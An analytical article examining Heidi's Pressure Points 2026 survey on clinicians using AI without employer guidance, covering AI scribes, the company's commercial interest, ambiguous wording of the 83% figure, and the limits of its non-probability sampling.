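# Heidi's Pressure Points 2026 survey on clinicians using AI without employer guidance

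## The survey, the company and the software it sells

*Pressure Points 2026* is a survey of how doctors, nurses and other clinicians use artificial intelligence at work. Heidi, a Melbourne company that sells AI note-taking software to clinicians, surveyed 1,823 people in 25 countries in May 2026 and published the results that July. The headline finding was that 83% of clinicians had started using AI while their workplaces were still working out rules for it. Heidi attributed this to paperwork, arguing that clinicians lose so much of the day and evening to writing records that they adopted tools to do the writing without waiting for an employer to choose one.

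Heidi issued its press release, *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (2026), at 8:19 p.m. New York time on 15 July. It was already 16 July in Melbourne, so both dates are in use. Heidi launched a global brand campaign, "Relief, on repeat", alongside the report. The title of a conference session on 21 July, Becker's Healthcare's *Get First Insights from Largest Clinician Survey on AI* (2026), was slightly exaggerated, because a year earlier the publisher Elsevier had surveyed 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries on AI and other subjects, as HIT Consultant (2025) reported.

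### How an AI scribe works

Heidi's main product is an AI scribe, software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Vendors also call this ambient AI, and the usual UK name is ambient voice technology.

The clinician starts a recording when the appointment begins. For a video appointment, Heidi's desktop program can record the call's audio directly. The clinician can also add information that isn't spoken during the appointment. In The Medical Post's *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (2026), Pete Kelly, a clinical psychologist in Ottawa, described importing earlier reports and questionnaire results so that the software "has the bigger picture". Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. Heidi said in 2025 that its scribe does not store the recordings.

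A transcript makes a poor medical record because people talk out of order and repeat themselves. A language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) therefore rewrites the transcript as a structured note. The clinician picks or builds a template with headings, and the model sorts the conversation under them. In an example Heidi gave the American Psychiatric Association, a patient says "I just feel empty all the time". The transcript keeps the phrase, and the model can summarise it under mood and affect in the psychiatrist's template. Tone of voice, facial expression and fidgeting don't reach the note unless the clinician describes them, which is a substantial gap in psychiatry. The same transcript can also be used to produce a referral letter, a summary for the patient or a set of billing codes. Heidi runs mostly on its own models rather than those of the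 large AI laboratories, according to Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026).

*AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, describes an AI scribe's output as a draft note for review after the appointment. This review is important because the clinician heard the conversation and can notice errors in the draft.

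Then the clinician files the note in the electronic health record, the software that holds a patient's notes, orders, letters and results. The note can transfer directly if the vendor has built a connection to that software; otherwise the clinician copies and pastes it. The Medical Post reported that in January 2026 Heidi had connections to only two of the record systems used in Canada, and that Pete Kelly's clinic used a different one, so he copied and pasted text back and forth between it and Heidi.

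Copying and pasting is clumsy, but it doesn't require help from an employer's IT department, so a doctor can sign up for a free account and start using a scribe the same day. Large numbers of clinicians probably could not have adopted scribes on their own if every scribe had first needed a connection to the hospital's records.

The problem that all this addresses is the documentation burden, meaning the time and effort that writing and filing clinical records takes. Tommy Gerschman, a paediatric rheumatologist in North Vancouver, told The Medical Post that a note used to take him about five minutes, but up to half an hour when he fell behind and had to catch up after his last patient or at the weekend. With Heidi it rarely takes more than five minutes whenever he does it. (He is one satisfied user, in an article about the company.)

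Burnout is exhaustion and detachment caused by work, and researchers measure it with standard questionnaires. Mass General Brigham calls documentation a major contributor to burnout. But a clinician can spend less time on notes and still be burnt out, so findings about documentation can't be assumed to apply to burnout, or vice versa.

A hallucination is content in an AI's output that has no basis in its input, such as a normal chest examination recorded in a draft note when nobody examined the chest. Leaving out a symptom that the patient mentioned is an omission, an error that clinicians also often make without AI. The Health Research Authority's *SHADOW Heidi Study*, a public summary of an accuracy study that Heidi sponsors in the UK, says that up to 90% of clinical notes contain at least one error, usually because something that came up in the consultation was left out.

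### Heidi's growth and its interest in the findings

Thomas Kelly, a former vascular surgery resident, founded Heidi in Melbourne with Waleed Mussa and Yu Liu. Blackbird, a venture capital firm that has backed the company since 2021, dates the founding to 2019 in its listing *Heidi Health*. Heidi launched its AI scribe in February 2024 and by March 2025 counted more than a million consultations a week. The count reached about two million by October 2025 and 2.7 million when the survey came out. These figures are Heidi's own, and a "patient interaction" is a looser unit than a patient or a clinician.

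In October 2025 Heidi raised US$65 million at a valuation of US$465 million, according to Medical Economics' *Heidi raises $65 million to expand AI care partner for clinicians* (2025). In September 2026, two months after publishing the survey, Heidi announced another US$340 million at a valuation of US$900 million. Only US$100 million of that bought shares, according to Dina's *Heidi raises $340m at a $900m valuation* (2026). The remaining US$240 million comes from a General Catalyst fund that pays for sales and marketing, then gets its money back plus a capped share of the revenue the spending produces. Heidi has close to 600 employees, and its annual recurring revenue reached US$50 million in April 2026, the month before the survey.

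How many clinicians use the product is less clear. Heidi claims a 53% market share of general practitioners in Australia and 60% in the UK, The Medical Post reported. The Australian figure is hard to reconcile with one from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, which has said that over 40% of GPs use AI scribes of any make. Perhaps Heidi means 53% of the GPs who use a scribe, which would be more than a fifth of all Australian GPs. Perhaps it counts everyone who ever opened an account, or the college's figure is out of date. Without a definition from Heidi, it isn't safe to conclude that more than half of Australian GPs use the product.

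Heidi's business model bears directly on the survey. The basic scribe is free, and 79% of its Canadian users were on the free version in January 2026. Some individuals upgrade, but contracts with hospital groups or health services are worth more, such as the one Heidi holds with the National Health Service (NHS) in the English Midlands. According to Blackbird, free use leads to these contracts when clusters of individual users generate enquiries, or when senior leaders ask for an evaluation because "their clinicians are already using Heidi". Blackbird has a stake in the company's success, but its account of the sales process is probably reliable.

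The claim that clinicians have adopted AI and their employers have not caught up is close to Heidi's sales pitch, and the company has used it as one. Eight days after releasing the survey, Heidi cited the 83% figure to hospital technology chiefs in *How health leaders and clinicians can align on AI priorities* (2026). It argued that they should let clinicians' preferences guide what they buy and treat integration with the health record as secondary. In Heidi's *Introducing*, an essay for the brand campaign, Thomas Kelly offers health systems relief from the compliance gaps created when clinicians work around broken systems.

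Heidi chose the questions and decided which answers to release, and it stood to gain from some answers more than others. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Heidi published at least one result that a vendor might have preferred to leave out. The survey found that accuracy is clinicians' biggest worry about AI, which Heidi took to mean that "fortune will favour the very best AI tools".

In October 2026, after the survey, the company expanded beyond notes with the launch of Heidi II. The new version adds agents, which are software that carries out tasks as well as writing them down (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*).

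### The published results

Heidi published its findings on several web pages. The two main ones are *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (Firmin-Guion, 2026), a longer version of the press release, and *Pressure points* (Firmin-Guion, 2026), a page of highlights. Grace Firmin-Guion is Heidi's media contact.

| Result | Share of clinicians | Where Heidi published it |
|---|---|---|
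| Documentation is their heaviest administrative task | 88% | Release and highlights |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 86% | Release and highlights |
| Have never used AI | Under 2% | Highlights |
| Call AI a consistent part of how they work | 57% | Release |
| Use AI without guidance from their employer | 83% | Release and highlights |
| Feel confident that AI tools are safe and adequately regulated | 56% | Release, longer version |
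| Say AI is helping them sustain a longer, more manageable career | 73% | Release and highlights |

The main reason for using AI was to save time on administration for 58% of clinicians, and 70% had adopted AI scribes. Daily use was more common among clinicians with 21 or more years in practice (62%) than among those with five years or less (51%). Heidi interprets this to mean that the people who had lost the most time to documentation over their careers adopted AI first. That is possible, but the figures only measure how often people use AI now, and Heidi has published nothing on when each group began. Senior clinicians may also have more freedom to choose their own tools.

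The 73% figure also calls for caution because it reflects clinicians' opinions about their own careers, not measurements of documentation hours or burnout. It is too early to know whether those who started using a scribe in 2024 or 2025 will stay in medicine longer.

Heidi gave the share of clinicians whose top concern is hallucination and accuracy as 68% in the release and 70% in the highlights, a difference that would be about 36 people in the full sample of 1,823. Different rounding or a different base (such as all respondents in one place and only AI users in the other) could explain it. Heidi has not published the number of people who answered each question, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, and the same uncertainty applies to every percentage in the table.

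A trade-press account, *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption* (Pennic, 2026), overstated two of the survey's results. It described 86% of the respondents as 86% "of the global clinical workforce". Heidi also found that 75% of clinicians believe their patients are open to their using AI, and a clinician who uses a scribe every day has some reason to believe this. Pennic reported instead that 75% of patients are comfortable with it, though Heidi did not survey patients.

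### What Heidi disclosed about its method

The methods note in the longer release gives, in two sentences, the number of respondents and countries, the month, the broad topics, and the fact that the sample included physicians and other health professionals from a range of specialties. The version that Heidi sent to news agencies has a one-sentence note that does not mention professions. Heidi distributes the full report through a download page, Heidi's *Pressure Points*, which has three headline figures and a quotation from a respondent but nothing on method. If the full report includes a methods section, Heidi has not reproduced it on any of its open pages.

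Those pages do not include the questionnaire, and without the exact questions and answer options, readers can't tell what respondents agreed to. Clinicians may answer "Do you use AI?" differently depending on whether AI means only a scribe or also includes a web search with a machine-written summary at the top. "Guidance" could mean a written policy or advice from a colleague.

Heidi most likely recruited some respondents through an open invitation on its own website. In *The future of healthcare needs your voice*, which also appeared on its Hong Kong site, Heidi asked clinicians to spend ten minutes on a survey for a "landmark public report" about what they need from AI. The invitation does not mention *Pressure Points* by name, but its purpose matches, and Heidi filed it under "Voice of the Clinician", the same label that appears on the report's download page. Heidi has not confirmed this,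 and it may also have recruited in other ways, such as through emails to its users or a commercial panel.

Heidi has not published a response rate either. If it recruited mainly by open invitation, no meaningful rate can be calculated, because nobody knows how many clinicians saw the invitation and did not respond.

Heidi's open pages don't mention weighting either. Weighting means counting some answers more than others so that the mix of countries or professions in the sample matches the mix in the population. It would matter here because 772 of the 1,823 respondents were Australian (Mitchell, 2026, *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load*). Without weights, the "global" percentages depend heavily on answers from Australia, Heidi's home market.

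Other surveys of clinicians have disclosed more about their methods. Elsevier reported the length of its questionnaire, the survey dates and the split between doctors and nurses, and explained that it weighted the answers by region and gave the two professions equal weight. Heidi also disclosed more about a separate survey of 1,000 NHS staff, which it released three weeks after the global one. It hired an outside polling company, Censuswide, for that survey. *Nine in 10 NHS staff use AI in their work, survey says* (Lagonsin, 2026) specifies that the survey covered staff in primary, secondary and community care and excluded trainees.

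## What the 83 percent measures

The 83% must count respondents who use AI in some particular relation to their employer's rules, but Heidi's and the trade press's descriptions of that relation differ in meaning. The figure can't be an adoption rate, though it is easy to mistake for one because Heidi put it in a headline next to the word "adopted". Fewer than 2% of respondents (at most 36 of the 1,823) had never used AI, so over 98% had tried it at least once, and 86% used it daily or several times a week.

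| Where the wording appears | What it attributes to 83% of clinicians | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, subheading (Firmin-Guion) | Adopted AI while workplace guidance and governance frameworks "were still being developed" | Order in time |
| Press release, body (Firmin-Guion) | Use AI "without guidance from their employer, a formal policy or a recommended tool" | Present state |
| Longer release, headline (Firmin-Guion) | "Began using AI in their practice" while governance frameworks were in development | Order in time |
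| Highlights page (Firmin-Guion) | Are "navigating AI in their practice alone" | Present state |
| Trade press (Pennic) | Began using AI before their employers set up formal frameworks or recommended tools | Order in time |

Some of these wordings are about whether clinicians began using AI before their employers had rules for it. The others mean that clinicians had no guidance in May 2026. Heidi made both claims in a single press release. Pennic also made both, and added later in the article that clinicians were using AI "completely alone".

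Another problem is that the headline of the longer release omits the word "workplace". "Governance frameworks" could therefore mean national regulation, which Heidi's head of legal affairs discussed in the same release. On that reading, the headline would cover a clinician in any country still writing its AI rules, even if her hospital had issued a detailed policy years ago.

### Whether use came before rules

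To find out whether clinicians started using AI before their employers gave guidance, a researcher has to ask about the time they started. A suitable question would be "When you first used AI in your clinical work, did your workplace have a policy, an instruction or a recommended tool for it?", with "don't know" as a possible answer. Asking clinicians which month they started and getting the policy's date from the employer would be better, because people misremember dates and may have missed a policy that existed at the time. To check the claim about the present, a researcher only has to ask whether the workplace has any of these things now.

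The two answers can differ for the same person. Suppose a doctor began using an AI scribe in March 2025 and her hospital issued a policy that September. She used AI before there were rules, but in May 2026 she is using it with guidance. The opposite is true of a nurse who started under one hospital's policy and now uses AI at a clinic that has none.

Employers probably don't often withdraw guidance, so most people who have none now also had none when they started using AI. If 83% really had no guidance in May 2026, the share who began without any was probably at least that high. But Heidi's headline also claims that guidance was on its way, which doesn't follow. An employer without an AI policy may be drafting one or may not plan to write one, and many clinicians wouldn't know which.

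The inference from starting without guidance to still lacking it is much weaker. If respondents were describing how they started, many could have had a policy by the time they took the survey, and it would be wrong to report that 83% "are using it without guidance".

Heidi's press release opens with a stronger claim, that clinicians are adopting AI faster than health systems can establish the governance to support them. A single survey can only compare those speeds by asking people to recall what has changed. In this one, 86% of respondents said their use of AI had grown over the previous twelve months, but Heidi has published nothing similar about guidance. It also has no earlier results to compare these with, since Heidi says this was the first time it had asked.

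The publisher Wolters Kluwer asked clinicians the same question about AI policies in 2025 and 2026. In *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 27% of doctors and nurses in 2026 were aware of a published AI policy at their organisation, up from 21% in 2025. The share answering "no" fell from 54% to 44%, and "don't know" rose from 25% to 29%. So policies, or at least awareness of them, seem to have been spreading slowly. Even these figures can't show whether any particular nurse started using AI before or after her hospital's policy appeared.

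Heidi's separate survey of 1,000 NHS staff suggests a third possible meaning. Lagonsin reported that 65% of those staff had largely navigated AI tools on their own initiative rather than through workplace guidance. This describes how people started using AI. A doctor who discovered a scribe through a colleague could truthfully agree, even if she later read her hospital's policy on it. Heidi also uses the unusual verb "navigating" for the 83%, so the global questionnaire may have contained a similar item. If it did, the 83% means something like "I mostly worked it out for myself", which is a weaker claim than either of the other two.

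The NHS figure changed meaning in the same way as the global one. Firmin-Guion (2026) wrote in *UK Pressure points* that 65% were acting on their own initiative, and in the next sentence that the workforce had made the shift "ahead of formal workplace guidance". In the trade press, *Survey* (Robinson, 2026) then merged the two statements, reporting that 65% were largely navigating the technology ahead of formal guidance.

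The exact wording of the question would resolve most of the uncertainty about what the 83 percent measures. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) includes the exact wording of any question whose results a researcher reports.

### 83% of whom

The denominator is also unclear. In the longer release, Firmin-Guion gave the 57% of clinicians for whom AI is a consistent part of work, and added in the same sentence that 83% "are doing so without guidance". Grammatically, "doing so" refers back to making AI a consistent part of one's work, so the 83% could be a share of the 57%. The two readings give very different numbers:

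- If the 83% is a share of all respondents, it is 0.83 × 1,823, or about 1,513 people.
- If it is a share of the 57%, it is 0.83 × 0.57 × 1,823, or about 862 people. That is 47% of the sample.

If the second reading is right, slightly less than half of the clinicians Heidi surveyed regularly use AI without employer guidance, and the headline is badly wrong.

Heidi's other pages support the first reading. The highlights page gives the figure as "83% of clinicians" and doesn't mention the 57%. On the download page, Firmin-Guion listed it between two others, 86% and 73%, that Heidi elsewhere gives as shares of all clinicians. In its article for hospital technology chiefs, Heidi wrote "as many as 83% of clinicians, globally". The Australian results also support this reading, since Mitchell reported that 57% of the Australian respondents called AI a consistent part of their work and, as a separate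 finding, that 85% used it without formal guidance. All of this ultimately comes from Heidi, so a misreading inside the company could have spread to every page, but careless wording in "doing so" is a much more likely explanation than an error in all the other descriptions.

Heidi may also have asked this question only of people who had used AI. That would barely change the figure, because they made up over 98% of the sample, and 83% of them is about 81% of all respondents.

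If the 83% does refer to all respondents, then between 15% and 17% of the sample used AI and did not fall into the "without guidance" group. These people did not necessarily have guidance from their employers, because some may have answered "don't know" or "not applicable", or skipped the question. Heidi hasn't published how it treated these cases. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) addresses part of this problem by stating that its percentages "reflect respondents answering each question".

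### Four hard cases

Even if the question and the denominator were settled, it would be unclear who belongs in the 83%. The most specific definition, in the body of the press release, describes clinicians working without guidance from an employer, a formal policy or a recommended tool. In ordinary English, that means they have none of the three. However, Heidi could also have counted everyone who lacked at least one, or meant the policy and the tool as examples of guidance. Four kinds of clinician show how much the reading affects who is counted.

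The 83% may include doctors who own their practices. A family doctor who owns her practice has no employer to give her guidance on AI, but she may have chosen her AI scribe carefully and written rules for her staff. In the American Medical Association survey, 23% of the 1,692 physicians owned all or part of their practice. Heidi hasn't published how many owners were in its sample or whether they could answer "not applicable". Any owners counted in the 83% make it a less accurate measure of how often employers fail to provide rules.

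A nurse whose hospital has a policy that she hasn't seen would honestly answer that she has no guidance, and the effect on her patients may be much the same as if the policy didn't exist. But her hospital has already written the rules and needs to tell people about them. She probably has many colleagues in the same position, since 24% of the nurses and 32% of the doctors in the 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey answered "don't know" about a published policy. Some of those who answered "no" must also have been mistaken. A survey of clinicians can only measure the guidance they know about, so measuring what exists requires a survey of employers or a look at their documents.

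A ban is clear guidance, so a doctor who uses a banned AI tool shouldn't be in the 83% if it means people whose employers have told them nothing. But he would fit the description "navigating AI in their practice alone", and he has no recommended tool. GPs in focus groups for *How are GPs using AI?*, a 2025 study by the British health think tank Nuffield Trust, suggested that some of the local NHS bodies that plan services forbid all AI use.

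Clinicians who have their employer's permission to use an AI tool may still be using an unauthorised one. Petersson and Holmén (2026) point out in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* that EU law requires AI tools for clinical purposes to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the rules for medical devices. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT haven't passed one. A Swedish doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion on a diagnosis is therefore using an unauthorised tool, even if she is following guidance from her head of department.

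A doctor whose employer recommends a tool but has no written policy could fall inside or outside the 83%, depending on what it measures. She is outside if it counts only people with none of the three things, and inside if it counts anyone who lacks at least one. She is also inside if the test is "formal guidance", the phrase Mitchell used for the Australian result. Some employers have a written policy but recommend no tool, since a policy needn't name any. Among the clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey who were aware of a policy, only 51% knew of one that lists approved and unapproved tools.

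Nuffield Trust avoided much of this difficulty by recording where GPs got their tools. Of 2,108 UK GPs, 13% used AI tools provided by their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves and 4% used both. So 17% of the GPs, or about three-fifths of the 28% who used AI, used at least one tool from their practice. The survey was earlier than Heidi's and covered only GPs in one country, so the two results don't contradict each other. But Nuffield Trust's result is much easier to interpret, because a GP generally knows whether the practice supplied the software, whereas respondents could interpret "guidance" in many ways.

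### Errors in retelling

Some of the confusion arose after Heidi published. In the heading "The Shadow AI Wave", Pennic treats all 83% as users of shadow AI, meaning tools that an employer hasn't authorised. But an employer who has issued no guidance hasn't forbidden anything, and may know that staff use scribes. In the same heading, Pennic also describes 83% of clinicians as adopting "ambient documentation", the function of an AI scribe. This can't be right, because Heidi's own figure for scribe adoption was 70%.

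Pennic also merged Heidi's two conflicting figures for concern about accuracy into "68% to 70%", which makes an unexplained discrepancy look like a range of estimates.

Three weeks after Pennic misreported 75% of clinicians as 75% of patients, TechRadar made a similar mistake. The headline of its article *'Patients are ready for this'* said that most patients are happy with NHS staff using AI, but Heidi had surveyed only staff, 70% of whom thought their patients were positive. TechRadar also misreported the 65% who had largely found their own way with AI as 65% "adopting AI", even though it reported in the same sentence that 90% use it.

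Heidi's *What patients want in their clinical AI experience* (2026) cites a study in the journal *JAMIA Open* in which 1,620 patients, or 73.6%, preferred future use of an AI scribe. This is close to the 75% in Heidi's survey, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, since the study asked patients about scribes and Heidi asked clinicians about AI in general. Heidi's article adds that 84% of men and 76% of women preferred future use. The overall figure can't normally be lower than the figures for both men and women, so these percentages probably have different denominators too.

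The answers to Wolters Kluwer's more careful question were also misread. TechTarget's *Survey* reported that only 27% of clinicians said their organisation "has a published policy" on generative AI, but that figure counts only those who knew of one. Another 29% answered that they didn't know whether there was one.

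## Who was asked and whom they represent

Heidi applies its 83% to clinicians "globally", but 772 of the 1,823 respondents (42%) were Australian. Australia has roughly 0.3% of the world's population. The other 1,051 came from 24 countries, an average of 44 each. Heidi hasn't published the number for any of these countries, so some may have supplied hundreds of people and others only one or two.

Heidi surveyed too few people in most countries to say much about each one. Firmin-Guion wrote that the documentation burden was consistent across "every geography, specialty, and career stage". But even if Heidi had picked 44 clinicians at random in one country and 88% of them had named documentation, the margin of error would be almost 10 points in either direction.

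The mix of professions could matter more than the mix of countries. In Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), 57% of doctors used AI for work but only 41% of nurses did, so a sample with few nurses would overstate clinicians' use of AI. Heidi hasn't published the mix of professions in its sample, which may include trainees and vets, since Heidi markets its software to both.

### The Australian answers

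Mitchell reported the Australian results separately, which allows a rough estimate for everyone else. About 1,513 of the 1,823 respondents (83%) had no guidance, including about 656 of the 772 Australians (85%). That leaves about 857 of the other 1,051, or 81.5%. This assumes that both percentages are shares of all respondents in each group. Because Heidi rounds to whole numbers, the true figure could be between 80.3% and 82.8%.

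| Result | Australia | All respondents | Implied for the other 24 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation is the heaviest administrative task | 92% | 88% | 85% |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Call AI a consistent part of their work | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Use AI without guidance | 85% | 83% | 81.5% |
| Concerned about hallucinations and accuracy | 69% | 68% | 67% |
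| Concerned about patient privacy | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| Confident that AI tools are safe and adequately regulated | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Say their patients are open to AI | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Say AI is helping them sustain a longer career | 74% | 73% | 72% |

Australia's large share of the sample explains very little of the 83% headline figure. If Heidi had weighted the answers so that Australians counted for almost nothing, the figure would have fallen by only a point or two. Weighting the other 24 countries by size might change it more, but only Heidi has the numbers to do that.

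The Australian answers are very similar to everyone else's, with the largest gap, on documentation, at seven points. Heidi takes this to mean that the problem is "universal". It may be, but the same pattern would appear if Heidi had reached the same kind of clinician in every country. A GP in Brisbane and a GP in Toronto who both follow an AI company's news may have more in common with each other than with their own colleagues.

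### How clinicians came to take part

An open invitation on Heidi's website is the only recruitment method for which there is any evidence, and that evidence is indirect. A banner across the top of the site asked clinicians to "Take the survey". Below it, Heidi advertised its scribe, with a button to get it free. The copy on the Hong Kong site, Heidi's *Clinicians*, was in English. Heidi doesn't say on its open pages which languages it offered the survey in, whether it paid respondents, or how it prevented people from answering twice or pretending to be clinicians.

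The respondents weren't necessarily Heidi's customers. Although 70% had adopted AI scribes, many companies sell them, and Heidi hasn't published how many respondents used its own. Clinicians who had never tried a scribe could also have come across the invitation while considering one.

Upheal (2026), which sells AI note-taking software to therapists, was more open about its recruitment. It disclosed that it had surveyed its own active users inside the product, and acknowledged that people who find a tool helpful are the most likely to respond. Upheal then argued that this bias was a less convincing explanation for its results after a second group gave the same answers eight months later. This argument is weak because if satisfied users were the most likely to respond in 2025, they probably were in 2026 too, and both surveys would have the same bias.

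In a probability sample, everyone in the population has some chance of being selected, and researchers know each person's chance. Standard calculations of a survey's accuracy require this knowledge, as Pfeffermann and Sverchkov explain in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art*. Drawing names at random from a national register of doctors would produce a probability sample. An open web invitation produces a non-probability sample, because nobody knows how likely any particular clinician was to see it and respond.

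Recruiting through banners and links on websites is called river sampling. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) warn in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* that recruiting from a single website will probably yield people who resemble one another. They also describe a more basic problem, exclusion bias, in which the vast majority of the population usually has no chance of taking part. A nurse who has never heard of Heidi is very unlikely to see a banner on its website. People who respond to an invitation may also differ from those who see it and ignore it.

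Interest in the subject is one likely difference. Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, tested whether people respond more readily to surveys on topics that interest them, and *The presentation of a web survey, nonresponse and measurement error* cites their work as evidence that they do. The bias is likely to be worst when people's reasons for responding are related to what the survey measures. Heidi promised a report on "exactly what clinicians need from AI". A doctor who uses AI every day has an obvious reason to spend ten minutes on that, while a doctor who has never tried it has much less. Fewer than 2% of Heidi's respondents had never used AI, as one would expect if the uninterested stayed away. (One would also expect it if nearly every clinician had tried AI by May 2026, so the figure can't settle the matter by itself.)

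### Why the usual margin of error does not apply

If Heidi had drawn its 1,823 respondents at random from all clinicians, and all of them had replied, the margin of error on the 83% would be:

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,823) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

In this formula, 0.83 and 0.17 are the shares of respondents inside and outside the group. The square root gives the typical error from random sampling, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a range wide enough to contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Here the range would be 81.3% to 84.7%.

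However, the formula only accounts for chance variation in who is sampled. It doesn't measure how much volunteers differ from everyone else, and with an open invitation that difference could be many times larger than 1.7 points. In a talk, Langer (2026) quoted the American Association for Public Opinion Research's view that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading".

Heidi's open pages rightly give no margin of error. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) allows researchers to report a measure of precision for a non-probability sample only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise, they should tell readers that the sample is a non-probability one and how this might affect the conclusions. AAPOR also expects researchers to name the websites or lists they recruited from, and to say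 so if they didn't weight the data. Heidi's open pages do none of this.

Baker and colleagues point out that adding respondents doesn't make a biased survey more accurate. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.3 million ballots from its readers and others and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. A non-probability sample can still give the right answer, and the magazine had correctly predicted every previous winner since 1920.

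A more recent example comes from India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 with official records. One used a non-probability sample, typically of about 25,000 people, and its estimates were off by an average of 37 percentage points, even after weighting. The other, a designed survey of about 2,700 people, was off by an average of 14 points.

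### How an excess of scribe users could change the result

Among respondents, 70% had adopted AI scribes. If 40% of all clinicians use one, scribe users would have to be 3.5 times as likely to respond as other clinicians to produce that figure. For example, out of 1,000 clinicians, if 35% of the 400 users (140 people) and 10% of the 600 non-users (60 people) responded, 140 of the 200 respondents would be scribe users. Such a response bias is quite plausible for a survey about AI on a scribe company's website.

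This would distort the headline only if scribe users and other clinicians lack guidance at different rates. Heidi hasn't published separate figures for the two groups, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose 90% of scribe users and 60% of other clinicians work with AI without guidance.

- In the sample, the overall share is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.
- In the population, it is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%.

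The survey would be nine points too high, over five times the margin of error that random sampling would give. If the two rates were reversed, the sample would show 69% and the population 78%, so the survey would be nine points too low. That could happen if most scribe users got both their scribe and instructions for using it from an employer. It is less likely if many signed up for free accounts on their own, which is how most of Heidi's Canadian users seem to have started. The 83% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, but this rests on a guess about the respondents that Heidi has not confirmed.

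Clinicians who don't use AI create a simpler problem. They can't be using it without guidance, so the share of clinicians doing so can't exceed the share who use AI at all. If Elsevier's 57% for doctors is even close to right, "83% of doctors use AI without guidance" is impossible, whatever employers have or haven't done. "83% of clinicians who use AI do so without guidance" could still be true. (Elsevier may have defined AI use more narrowly than Heidi, which would raise the ceiling.)

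It takes only a slight tendency for the wrong people to answer to produce errors of this size. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, describe an approach developed by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in which the error depends on the size of the population as well as the sample. Meng's formula for the error is:

ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the number of people in the population and n is the number who respond. σ measures how much people's answers vary, and ρ is the correlation between responding and giving a particular answer. With 20 million clinicians (an illustrative number), 1,823 respondents and a true figure of 72%, the square root is about 105 and σ is 0.45. A correlation of 0.002, which researchers in most contexts would treat as zero, then produces the nine-point error.

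### The NHS survey

Heidi's survey of 1,000 NHS staff is a useful comparison because an outside pollster, Censuswide, conducted it. Lagonsin reported that 90% used AI in their clinical work. One third used it often, and 10% had never used it in a clinical setting.

Four in five said their administrative burden had increased, and three quarters regularly felt stretched beyond what they could manage in working hours. On average they spent 1.3 hours on administration on top of a full day of patient care. Documentation was the most common pressure, named by 56% overall, 70% of allied health professionals, 63% of pharmacists and 61% of nurses. GPs most often named referrals and letters (52%), and surgeons most often named chasing test results (67%).

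Respondents thought AI added the most value in general administration (75%), drafting referrals and letters (73%) and writing up notes (72%). When asked what policymakers should prioritise, 35% chose clear accountability when AI contributes to a clinical decision and 34% chose data protection. Among those not currently using AI, the most common reason for not using it was a lack of clear policy, but only 18% gave this reason, which is about 18 people if this group was about a tenth of the sample.

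| Subject | Global survey | NHS survey |
|---|---|---|
| Never used AI | Under 2% | 10% |
| Frequent use | 86% daily or several times a week | About 33% "often" |
| Change in use over the past year | 86% increased | 94% increased or stayed the same |
| Employer guidance | 83% without it | 65% largely on their own initiative |
| Documentation | 88%, heaviest task | 56%, a pressure |
| Concern about accuracy | 68% or 70% | 28% |
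| Concern about patient privacy | 59% | 35% |
| Concern about over-reliance | 47% | 30% |
| Patients' attitude, according to clinicians | 75% open | 70% positive |
| AI is helping to sustain a longer career | 73% | 63% |

Every figure that can be compared directly is less dramatic in the NHS survey. Differences between countries probably explain only a small part of this. In the global survey, Australians and other respondents differed by at most seven points on the questions with published results, whereas the two surveys differ by 32 points on documentation and about 40 on accuracy. The UK could still be unusual. Heidi could test this by publishing the answers of any British clinicians in the global survey. There may have been few, since Firmin-Guion described the NHS survey as the first time Heidi had asked NHS workers for their views.

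Differences in question format probably explain much of the gap in concerns between the two surveys. The four published concerns in the global survey add up to 215%, so respondents must have been able to choose several, even though Heidi calls accuracy their "top concern". The three published concerns in the NHS survey add up to 93%, which would fit a question that allowed only one answer. If the formats did differ in this way, the percentages would differ greatly even if both groups were equally worried.

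Accuracy ranked first in the global survey but behind privacy and over-reliance in the NHS survey. A limit on answers doesn't explain this difference in order so easily. Perhaps the global sample contained more scribe users, who see errors in draft notes every day.

The answer options may also have affected how often respondents chose documentation. NHS staff could apparently choose referrals and letters as a separate pressure. If the global questionnaire had no such option, a GP who was tired of writing letters would probably have chosen documentation.

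The career benefit figures are the easiest to compare because both surveys described the benefit in the same words. Only people who use AI can say that it's helping them, and the NHS survey had more non-users. Dividing by the share who had used AI gives 63 / 0.90 = 70% in the NHS survey and 73 / 0.98 = about 74% in the global one, which removes more than half of the ten-point gap. The same adjustment to the guidance figures gives 72% and 85%, which are still far apart, but those questions may have asked about different things.

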